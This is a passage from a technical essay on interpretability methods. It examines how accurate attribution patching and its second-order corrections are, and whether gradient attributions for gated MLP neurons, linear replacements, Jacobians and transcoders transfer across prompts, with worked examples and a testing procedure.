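Activation patching changes only component i, so only the first term belongs in the correction. The other terms describe the effect of changing several components together. Isolating the first term exactly requires a separate product for each component, which eliminates the saving in computation.

### The neuron's own curve or the network after it

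Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network rather than from the curvature of the patched component. For MLP neurons scored at the pre-activation, they found that the curvature of the whole network exceeded that of the activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and that the two curvatures had a correlation of only 0.04. A correction based on the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%. If they are right, fixing the local slope of GELU or SiLU would do little to reduce the error.

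The chain rule gives a way to check this. Let L′ and L″ be the first and second derivatives of L with respect to the neuron's output h, where h = f(z). The gradient at the pre-activation is L′·f′(z), as before, and differentiating it again with the product rule gives

d²L/dz² = L″·f′(z)² + L′·f″(z)

The first term is the downstream network's curvature times the square of the neuron's slope. The second is the neuron's own curvature times the downstream gradient, so a local estimate of the error should be ½·L′·f″(z)·δ². Zhang and Wang give it as ½·f″(z)·δ², without L′.

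The missing factor, L′, matters because it differs from neuron to neuron in both size and sign. Suppose two GELU neurons are at z = 0, where f″ is 0.80, and the downstream network is perfectly linear. If L′ is 0.01 for one neuron and −2 for the other, their full second derivatives are 0.008 and −1.6. The neuron's own curve produces all of the curvature in both cases, yet f″ alone can't predict either value. The correlation between f″ and the full second derivative should therefore be near zero whether the curvature comes mainly from the neuron or from the downstream network.

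In the formula, a linear downstream network makes L″ zero and leaves only the neuron's own curvature times L′. This contradicts Zhang and Wang's further argument that the downstream path passes on little of the neuron's curvature because most of the path is linear.

Their other two findings are hard to reconcile. If the full curvature were at least twice f″, then ½·f″(z)·δ² would be at most half the true second-order term, and adding it could not turn an error of about 35% into one of 750%. The figures may come from different neurons, or the ratio may vary so widely that its typical value means little. The printed formula would, however, produce a correction that is far too large for neurons with a small L′.

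Their own measurements at two points of the same neurons offer a better test. The table gives median relative errors.

| Model | Where they scored the neuron | Attribution patching | After one correction step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Pre-activation | 35.2% | 11.7% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | Post-activation | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pre-activation | 35.4% | 15.6% | 56% |
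| Pythia-2.8B | Post-activation | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Small | Pre-activation | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63% |

Patching z and patching h have the same true effect, and the downstream network is the same in both cases. For any one neuron, the two errors therefore differ by an exact amount:

error at z − error at h = L′·[f(z + δ) − f(z) − f′(z)·δ]

The bracket is the error from the neuron's own local slope, which the Taylor bound limits. The error at h comes only from the downstream network. If that network caused most of the error in pre-activation scores, post-activation scores would have similar errors. In Pythia-2.8B, with the same number of measurements at both points, the median error is 35.4% for pre-activation scores and 6.2% for post-activation scores. Medians don't subtract exactly, but a gap this wide means that the neuron's own curve causes most of the error in pre-activation scores.

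If the downstream network causes most of the error, an analyst needs second derivatives of the whole network for every kind of score, but if the neuron's own curve causes most of it, the analyst can multiply L′ by the actual change in h and needs no second derivatives. This product is the post-activation score, which reduces the median error in Pythia-2.8B from 35.4% to 6.2%, while the Hessian-vector correction at the pre-activation reduces it only to 15.6%. The correction includes both terms of the second derivative, so its success on pre-activations doesn't show which term was responsible.

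Zhang and Wang's advice is consistent with this. They attribute the small gains on post-activations to the nearly linear computation that follows, and recommend ordinary attribution patching there.

Their claim does hold for attention heads, which they scored at the head's output. A patch there doesn't pass through an activation function in the head itself, so the downstream network must cause all of the error. The same is true of the residual stream, where the median error was 45% in Pythia-410M and 42% in GPT-2. Those patches replace a whole vector, so the change is much larger than for one neuron. The downstream network also contains later MLP neurons, so the error can still come from GELU or SiLU curves, and in gated models from products of gates and values.

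### Measurements on gated neurons

Zhang and Wang report the same general pattern across SwiGLU and GeGLU models, but they tested single neurons only in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use GELU without gates. In the gated models, they tested attention heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also tested the output of whole MLP layers, where the median error was 46% before correction and 16% after.

A gated neuron's own curvature has an extra part. If a patch changes the gate input by δg and the value input by δu, the second-order term for a SwiGLU neuron is half of

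L″·(u·SiLU′(g)·δg + SiLU(g)·δu)² + L′·(u·SiLU″(g)·δg² + 2·SiLU′(g)·δg·δu)

The last product is the local version of the interaction between the gate and the value. When the example neuron goes from both inputs low to both high, with L′ = 1 and L″ = 0, the correction moves the estimate from −0.43 to −1.75, further from the true change of +5.28. Using five steps gives an estimate of 5.01. A one-step correction is therefore risky for a gate that opens, even when the rest of the network is linear.

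In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) estimated the effect of every neuron in three MLP layers of each of three gated models. Gemma-2-9B uses GeGLU, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B use SwiGLU. Each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B and 25,600 in Qwen3-32B. L was the difference between two logits, and the tasks involved names, facts and subject–verb agreement.

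The errors of attribution patching were small. In Gemma-2-9B, the absolute errors over a layer added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total absolute effects. In the Qwen3 models, this share averaged below 2% in four of six combinations of model and task, and exact patches of 16 neurons per layer brought the other two below 2%.

These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A ratio of totals gives more weight to neurons with large effects, while a median of relative errors counts every neuron equally. A difference of logits also avoids one source of curvature, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities.

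A bigger uncertainty is that Zhang and colleagues don't specify which of a gated neuron's numbers they patched. The usual choice would be the output h, which would be expected to give low errors like these. If they patched h, the score accounts exactly for the gate's curve and its product with the value, and all the error comes from the downstream network. The results would then support ranking gated neurons by their output, but they would not show how well a gradient predicts the effect of the gate input or the value input.

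The Guided-AP method improves the estimates with a limited number of exact patches. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons in a layer tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP first patches 64 neurons, drawn evenly from eight groups sorted by the size of their estimates. It adds the median error of this sample to the estimate of every neuron that it doesn't patch. It uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

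The table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B. The Hessian-vector corrections and integrated gradients were applied only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, and the other neurons kept their first-order scores.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds per layer | Facts: error | Facts: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
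| Hessian-vector correction, 1 step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Hessian-vector correction, 4 steps | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

The derivative methods all end with nearly the same error because most of the remaining error comes from the thousands of neurons they do not adjust. Guided-AP has a lower error because it adjusts those neurons too. Compared with using the same time only for exact patches, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 11% to 24% in the Qwen3 models.

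The median error has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the adjustment nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

The timings also weaken the case for second-order corrections of individual neurons. On the names task, correcting 256 neurons in four steps took slightly longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, and on the factual task it took more than twice as long. An exact patch needs only a forward pass, and a GPU can run many forward passes together.

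Errors of 1% or 2% are small enough for rounding to matter. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the model's final step at higher numerical precision and rescored the same estimates, Guided-AP's advantage fell from 17% to 10% on the names task in Gemma-2-9B and from 17.5% to 8% on the factual task in Qwen3-32B. Guided-AP and exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates both already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so the improvement mostly concerns neurons with small effects.

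A second version of Guided-AP reuses corrections from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores are commonly averaged over prompts, but averaging over 100 prompts did not cancel the errors, because a head's error tends to repeat from prompt to prompt. Most of the errors that remained also had the same sign across heads. A correction learned from 50 other prompts reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual statements. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the learning sample favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large.

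### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

All these errors are in estimates of the effect of patching one component while the rest of the network responds normally. Circuit researchers, however, usually look for a set of components that reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace everything outside it. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

Redundancy is the simplest reason. In Shrikumar and colleagues' capped sum of two inputs, either input alone is enough for the full output, so an accurate score for each is zero. A circuit built from those scores would leave out both inputs and lose the whole output. DeepLIFT gives each input a score of ½, which is wrong about the effect of patching that input alone but leads to the right circuit. Removing many components together adds a Hessian term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ for every pair, which the effects of single patches don't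 include.

The choice of a circuit also depends on the order of the scores, not their size. RelP's success in finding small circuits in Llama 3.1 is therefore weak evidence that each score is accurate. Conversely, scores can become more accurate without changing order. Guided-AP adds the same number to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't patch, which lowers the average error but leaves those neurons in the same order from most positive to most negative. Zhang and Wang's correction sometimes has a similar effect. On the names task in Gemma-2-2B, one step cut the error on the top five heads from 16.5% to 9.1% but raised the rank correlation with the true effects over all heads only from 0.650 to 0.654.

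Zhang and Wang also tested their method on MIB, a benchmark for circuits made of edges. One of its measures selects edges with the most positive scores and rewards circuits that recover the model's performance. The other selects edges by absolute score and penalises any deviation from the model's performance, in either direction. The five-step correction beat attribution patching on both measures in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was the names task in Gemma-2-2B:

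| Method | Recovered performance (higher is better) | Deviation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| Hessian-vector correction, 1 step | 1.35 | 0.051 |
| Hessian-vector correction, 5 steps | 2.15 | 0.054 |
| Integrated gradients, all components together | 3.29 | 0.054 |

On this task, the five-step correction had less than half the error of attribution patching on the top five heads, but its circuits deviated more from the full model. A version of integrated gradients that moves all components along the path together had the highest recovery. Its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions, so they poorly estimate the effect of patching one component. A circuit test also changes many components together, which may be why this version did so well.

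## When an attribution at one input predicts the neuron's behaviour on others

A gradient score from one prompt may correctly predict the effect of a small change on that prompt, a large change on that prompt, or a change on another prompt, and each of these is a stronger claim than the last. GELU and SiLU are smooth, so a derivative always predicts the effect of small changes. Integrated gradients and second-order corrections can help with large changes, but they don't show whether the score applies to another prompt.

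In the example neuron, a score can be correct for large changes on one prompt and still be wrong on another. While the gate input g stays at 2, the output is exactly linear in u, so the gradient with respect to u, 1.76, is correct for a change of any size. On a prompt with g = −3, that gradient is −0.14. A score can also transfer between prompts but be wrong for large changes. Two prompts with g = −3 and u = 3 have the same gate gradient, −0.26, so the score transfers for small changes. But it does not predict that raising g to 2 on either prompt would increase the output by 5.71.

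### What has to match between two prompts

Let D be the downstream gradient, ∂L/∂h. If an analyst takes the gradient for the gate input on prompt A and wants to use it on prompt B, the chain rule gives the ratio between the two:

gradient on B / gradient on A = (D_B/D_A) · (SiLU′(g_B)/SiLU′(g_A)) · (u_B/u_A)

An attribution score from one prompt transfers to another only if the downstream gradient, gate slope and value input are all similar, unless their differences happen to cancel. The gradient is the product of these three factors, so modest differences compound. If each factor is 20% lower on the second prompt, the gradient there is about half as large.

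The corresponding ratio for the value input is

gradient on B / gradient on A = (D_B/D_A) · (SiLU(g_B)/SiLU(g_A))

The value's gradient has no factor of u, and it contains the gate's output instead of the gate's slope. This matters when the gate is open on both prompts. SiLU's slope stays between 1.0 and 1.1 for every g above 2, but its output keeps growing, from 1.76 at g = 2 to 3.93 at g = 4. If u and D are the same on two prompts with these values of g, the gate's gradient hardly changes between them, while the value's gradient more than doubles.

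The downstream gradient D depends partly on the choice of L. The direct path to a token's logit contributes the dot product of w_out and that token's unembedding vector, ignoring the final normalisation. If L is the logit of the correct next token, D changes whenever the correct token does. A neuron that promotes "there" has a positive D when "there" is correct, but D may be near zero or negative when another token is correct. Measuring the same token's logit on every prompt removes this source of variation. The rest of D comes from paths through later layers, so D also depends on which gates are open in those layers.

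An analyst who can run the model on prompt B can compute most of this instead of assuming it. One forward pass gives g_B and u_B, and the neuron's formula then gives the gate's slope and output exactly. A backward pass gives D_B. But a general description of a neuron has to cover prompts that nobody has run, and for those the assumptions are still needed.

### Three transfers with the example neuron

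Suppose D is 1 on every prompt, and prompt A has g = 2 and u = 3. The gradients on prompt A are then 3.27 for the gate and 1.76 for the value. The table gives the correct gradients on three other prompts.

| Prompt B | g | u | Gate gradient | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open wider | 3 | 3 | 3.26 | 2.86 |
| Gate closed | −3 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Value reversed | 2 | −3 | −3.27 | 1.76 |

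With the gate open on both prompts, A's gate gradient is almost exactly right for B. A's value gradient has the right sign but is 38% too low.

When the gate is closed on prompt B, both gradients computed on prompt A have the wrong sign for B and are about 12 times too large. Examining prompt A alone would not reveal this, because its gradients correctly describe the neuron when the gate is open.

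When the value input changes sign, A's gate gradient has the right size but the wrong sign, while its value gradient is exactly right. Dividing the gate gradient by u gives 1.09 on both prompts, so the result transfers between them. The analyst can then say that opening the gate further amplifies whatever the value input contributes, rather than that it raises the output, and this is true on both prompts.

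### What an average over a dataset describes

Averaging gradients over a dataset gives one figure per neuron. Whether that figure is useful depends on how much the gate's state varies. If g is 2 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, the average gradient for u is 2.31. This is 31% too high on the first half and 19% too low on the second, but it has the right sign on both.

Now suppose g is −3 on 75% of prompts and 2 on the rest. (Dam and Gopalakrishnan found 62% to 83% of gates closed at a given token.) The average gradient for u is

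0.25 × 1.76 − 0.75 × 0.14 = 0.33

No prompt has this slope. It is about a fifth of the correct slope when the gate is open and has the wrong sign when the gate is closed. If the gate were open on only 7.5% of prompts, the average would be zero, and the value input would seem to have no effect.

If u rose by one unit on every prompt, the mean output over all the prompts would rise by the average, 0.33. That could be useful to someone who plans to add the same vector to the residual stream everywhere, but it doesn't describe the neuron's response on any particular prompt.

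Multiplying the average SiLU slope by the average value input, u, can give a different figure from the average gate gradient. Suppose the gate and value inputs are both high on half the prompts and both low on the other half, as might happen in a neuron whose two inputs detect the same concept. The average slope is 0.50 and the average u is 1.5, so their product is 0.75. The true average gate gradient is 1.64, because the slope is steep on the same prompts where u is large.

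Sorting the prompts by gate state before averaging avoids mixing open and closed gates in one average. In the example with 75% of gates closed, the value gradient is 1.76 for the open group and −0.14 for the closed group, and each is correct for its own prompts. Raising the value input therefore raises the output when the gate is open and slightly lowers it when the gate is closed. The group sizes show how often each case occurs.

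The gate's gradient needs finer groups, because it also depends on the sign of u and on whether g is above or below −1.28. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that strong activations of gated neurons nearly always have a positive gate input, but that positive and negative value inputs are about equally common. Averaging the gate's gradient over open gates alone could therefore still give nearly zero, because values of opposite sign cancel.

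They suggest treating each neuron as two features, one for positive outputs and one for negative. When g is large, the earlier formula for the gradient with respect to the residual stream reduces to roughly

u·w_gate + g·w_value

If g and u have similar magnitudes, the gradient points roughly along w_value + w_gate when u is positive, and along w_value − w_gate when u is negative. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average directions at high activations roughly matched this prediction. The example neuron behaves the same way if its two weight vectors are at right angles and equally long. With both inputs high, its gradient has a cosine of 0.96 with w_value + w_gate. Reversing the value input gives a gradient with a cosine of −0.55 to the original, so one average direction would represent neither case well.

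### How linear whole layers are

If MLP layers were close to linear, one slope would work for every input and the gate's state would hardly matter. Several studies have found surprising linearity, but in parts of the model much larger than a neuron.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time with a fixed linear map. He fitted each map by regularised least squares to the layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured the model's perplexity on other text. The table gives the smallest and largest increases in perplexity among the layers he tested in each model.

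| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

A small rise in perplexity when a layer is replaced can mean that the layer is nearly linear, or that it adds too little to the residual stream for its nonlinearity to matter. Balogh suggests that the second explanation may apply to middle layers. The rise also grows quickly when several layers are replaced together. Replacing any one of twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by at most about 2.5%. Those increases would compound to roughly 34%, but replacing all twelve at once raised perplexity by 246% before any further training.

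The linear map also does badly on a small number of tokens, which the averages don't show. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP raised the loss by a median of only 0.003 per token, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Balogh tried to predict which tokens needed the MLP. He listed 221 tokens with a high average loss increase in one set of Wikipedia articles, and 149 of them appeared often enough in another set to check. Only 31.5% of those still had a high increase there, and for 26.8% the linear map gave a *lower* loss than the MLP. The correlation between a token's loss increases in the two sets was 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06.

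A classifier that read the residual stream did only slightly better than chance at this prediction, yet it could still send 25% to 56% of positions in GPT-2 through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Its many mistakes did little harm because using the linear map barely affects perplexity at most positions. For attribution, the classifier's near-chance accuracy is a reason not to assume that a slope measured on a word in one context holds for the same word in another.

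None of this means that individual neurons are linear. Suppose one neuron reads z, and another reads −z and writes in the opposite direction. Because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, the pair computes exactly z, and a linear map could replace it without changing the output. But at z = 3 the first neuron contributes a slope of 1.09 and the second −0.09, and at z = −3 the slopes swap. An attribution for either neuron would not transfer between the two inputs, even though the layer's slope is 1 everywhere.

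GPT-2 and Pythia also have no gates. For a standard normal pre-activation, the best linear fit captures about 72% of the variance in a GELU neuron's output and 80% in a SiLU neuron's. For a SwiGLU neuron with independent standard normal g and u, it captures only 12%. The gated neuron's fit is better if u usually stays far from zero, so the 12% figure isn't an estimate for real models. Still, results from ungated layers are poor evidence about gated ones.

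### Similar Jacobians and averaged Jacobians

A more direct approach is to compare derivatives across inputs. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared 50 Jacobians in pairs at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has gated MLPs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between Jacobians from unrelated inputs reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, similarity in the middle layers was around 0.5.

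These Jacobians cover a whole transformer block, including attention and the residual path that copies the block's input to its output. The score compares only the strongest output directions of each matrix, weighted by their strength. It ignores which input directions produce them, and it ignores sign, so a Jacobian and its negative would have a similarity of 1. High scores therefore suggest that a block tends to write to the same few directions on different inputs, but they don't rule out the sign reversals that a closed gate or a negative value input causes.

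In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested whether an average Jacobian works on new inputs. They used relations between words, such as a noun and its plural, with a fixed prompt for each relation. In GPT-J, they computed the Jacobian from the first word's representation in an early-to-middle layer to the model's final representation just before it predicts the second word. They averaged this Jacobian over eight word pairs, multiplied it by the representation of a new word, and checked whether the result gave the same most likely next token as the model.

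| Relations | Average Jacobian alone | With a scaling factor and a constant vector |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations, such as facts and word meanings | 40% | 61% |

The constant vector helps because derivatives measure how the output changes but not its overall level. In Llama-7B, results also differed widely between relations in other languages. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the average Jacobian matched 56% of plurals alone and 68% with the extra terms. For the typical colours of things, it matched 19% alone and 70% with the extra terms.

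These tests show that an averaged derivative can transfer to new words when the relation and the prompt stay fixed. Keeping them fixed favours transfer, much as averaging within one gate state does. Arora and colleagues' held-out sentence pairs also favoured transfer, because they shared the sentence structures of the pairs used for scoring. Xia and Kalita's Jacobians span about 20 layers of attention and MLPs, so single neurons could behave very differently from one word to the next while the Jacobian stayed stable. Matching the most likely token is also a fairly loose test, and Xia and Kalita didn't check whether the average Jacobian predicts the effect of changing the first word's representation.

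### A Jacobian that is exact at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, treats the divisors in normalisation layers, the attention weights and the output of each SwiGLU gate as constants during the backward pass. Multiplying the resulting matrix, the "detached Jacobian", by the input embeddings gives the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The method works on Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other model families.

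The match follows from the construction, which for a SwiGLU neuron amounts to freezing the gate. The example neuron with both inputs high becomes 1.76·u, which gives the correct output of 5.28 at u = 3. On a prompt where g is −3 and u is still 3, the frozen version also gives 5.28, but the true output is −0.43.

The detached Jacobian can be wrong even for tiny changes on the original prompt. Raising g from 2 to 2.1 increases the example neuron's output by 0.33, but the detached Jacobian predicts no change. The ordinary gradient predicts this change correctly but doesn't reproduce the output when multiplied by the input. In general, no single matrix both predicts small changes and reproduces the output, so an analyst has to decide which matters.

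Matching one output also constrains a matrix only weakly. A d × d matrix has d² entries, but matching the output at one input gives only d equations, so infinitely many matrices produce that output and differ on other inputs. Golden notes that his matrix reproduces the output only at the exact input where he computed it, not in its neighbourhood, and that every new sequence needs a new matrix. "Locally linear" in his title therefore has a narrower meaning than a reader might expect.

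### Transcoders and fixed connections

Another strategy is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, whose connections don't change from input to input. A transcoder is a wide ReLU layer trained to imitate the MLP's output while keeping only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the motivation with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames fail to on other prompts. Gradient times input has the same limitation.

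Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it writes. When an earlier feature has activation a, it adds a times its decoder vector to the stream. A later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. Ignoring normalisation and paths through attention, the contribution of the earlier feature to the later one's pre-activation is

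a · (decoder vector of the earlier feature · encoder vector of the later feature)

The dot product in brackets depends only on the weights, so only a varies between inputs. An analyst can list a feature's strongest possible connections without choosing any prompts, then look at activations to see which connections matter on a particular prompt. Whether the later feature fires depends on all the contributions together and on its threshold, not on the bracketed term alone.

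Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to infer what features do without reading the text that activates them. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and its strongest examples were passages such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They made this prediction before seeing the text, but it comes from a case study, and they checked only the feature's strongest activations.

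The weight term is fixed for the *transcoder*, however, and the transcoder only approximates the MLP. The example neuron shows how the two can come apart. A single feature, 1.76·ReLU(g + u − 2), reproduces its four original states almost perfectly but fails on two new inputs:

| g | u | Gated neuron | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
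| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | 0 |

The feature adds g and u, so a very large gate input can make up for a missing value input, which never happens in the real neuron. The feature's gradients can be wrong even where its output matches the neuron's. When both inputs are high, the feature's gradient is 1.76 for both g and u, while the neuron's is 3.27 for g and 1.76 for u.

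### Whether the replacements respond like the original

Most evaluations of transcoders compare outputs. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers produced the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. As the table above illustrates, such agreement doesn't establish that the two models would respond the same way to a change.

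Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders respond to small input changes as the original MLP does. On 64 passages of web text, they measured the cosine between each transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Unlike Skifstad and colleagues' score, this measure accounts for input directions and sign. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3.

Part of this gap is unavoidable because the transcoder has around 50 features active at a time, and a matrix built from so few parts can't match the full Jacobian of a layer with 10,240 neurons. But an equally small set of the MLP's own most active neurons did at least as well across the late layers, and usually 0.1 to 0.2 better.

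Almost all of the agreement came from features that closely resembled a single neuron. The encoder and decoder vectors of these "neuron features" both have a cosine above 0.7 with those of one neuron, taking w_value ± w_gate as the neuron's encoder. Neuron features alone reached the same 0.3 as the full transcoder, while the remaining features together reached about 0.05. The remaining features may still correspond to concepts that interest a researcher, but their connections are of little use for predicting how the MLP responds to small changes.

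The neuron features also give some support for splitting a neuron by state, because training separated cases that an average over the whole neuron would mix. A matched neuron in layer 22 typically had two of these features, one for each sign of its output, and each feature was active about a third as often as the neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only derivatives and list larger interventions as untested. Even if a transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's perfectly on ordinary text, that wouldn't show that the transcoder still approximates the MLP when a patch opens a closed gate.

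A related approach uses sparse autoencoders and keeps the original MLP. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues (2025) train one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, and encourage the Jacobian between the two sets of features to have few large entries. They then varied one input feature at a time and plotted the response of one output feature. About 88% of these relations were linear, so in those cases the derivative described the whole curve. Lowering an input feature by 1 usually changed the output feature by about as much as the Jacobian predicted. In about 2.5% of samples, however, the Jacobian entry was near zero but the actual change was large, as would happen with a threshold or a saturated unit.

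A neuron can respond linearly to a feature in one context and have a different slope in another. A gated neuron's response to u would always pass this linearity test, even though its slope changes with the gate. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence about large changes on one input, but much weaker evidence about transfer to other inputs.

### A check for one neuron

Since none of these results settles how a particular gated neuron behaves, an analyst who wants to generalise from one attribution has to test it on other inputs. A modest experiment is enough:

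1. Run the model on varied text and record g and u for the neuron. Sort the tokens by gate range (above 0, between −1.28 and 0, and below −1.28 for SwiGLU) and by the sign of u.
2. Draw perhaps 50 tokens from each group, all from different documents. Choose one as the reference and compute the gradient there.
3. Choose a small and a large change to g or u, within the range that occurs in real text. Multiply each by the reference gradient to predict its effect on L.
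4. Make the same changes on all the other tokens, let the later layers recompute, and measure the actual effects.
5. For each group, report how often the prediction had the right sign and how large the error was.

The groups matter because the usual ways of choosing examples leave some of them out. A random sample consists mostly of closed gates, while a list of the strongest activations contains almost none. Strong activations can also make a neuron look more consistent than it is. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a language model distinguished two neurons by their strongest examples about as well as it distinguished two transcoder features, but it did noticeably worse for neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

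For the example neuron, suppose the reference has g = 2 and u = 3, and D is 1 everywhere. The gradient predicts that raising g by 1 adds 3.27 to L, and that raising it by 5 adds 16.36. The measured effects are:

| Test token | Raise g by 1 | Right sign? | Raise g by 5 | Right sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, u = 3 | 3.29 | Yes | 15.70 | Yes |
| g = 2, u = −3 | −3.29 | No | −15.70 | No |
| g = −3, u = 3 | −0.29 | No | 5.71 | Yes |
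| g = −3, u = −3 | 0.29 | Yes | −5.71 | No |

With equal numbers of tokens in each group, the prediction has the right sign half the time for either change, no better than guessing. The separate rows show that the prediction is accurate when the gate is open and u is positive, and reliably wrong when u is negative. With a closed gate, the sign depends on how far g moves, because the larger change opens the gate.

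Sign agreement alone isn't sufficient. In the last row, the prediction for the smaller change has the right sign but is 11 times too large. Relative errors become very large when the true effect is close to zero, so it is safer to divide the total absolute error in a group by the total absolute effect, and to report the average absolute error as well. Effects too small to distinguish from rounding error should not count towards sign agreement. With 50 tokens in a group, an agreement of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

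If the prediction fails, a second calculation can show why. The analyst keeps D from the reference token but computes the change in h exactly, using each test token's own g and u. If the errors mostly disappear, differences in the gate and value inputs caused them, and a separate description for each group should work. If the errors remain, the downstream network responds differently on those tokens, and sorting them by the neuron's own state won't help.
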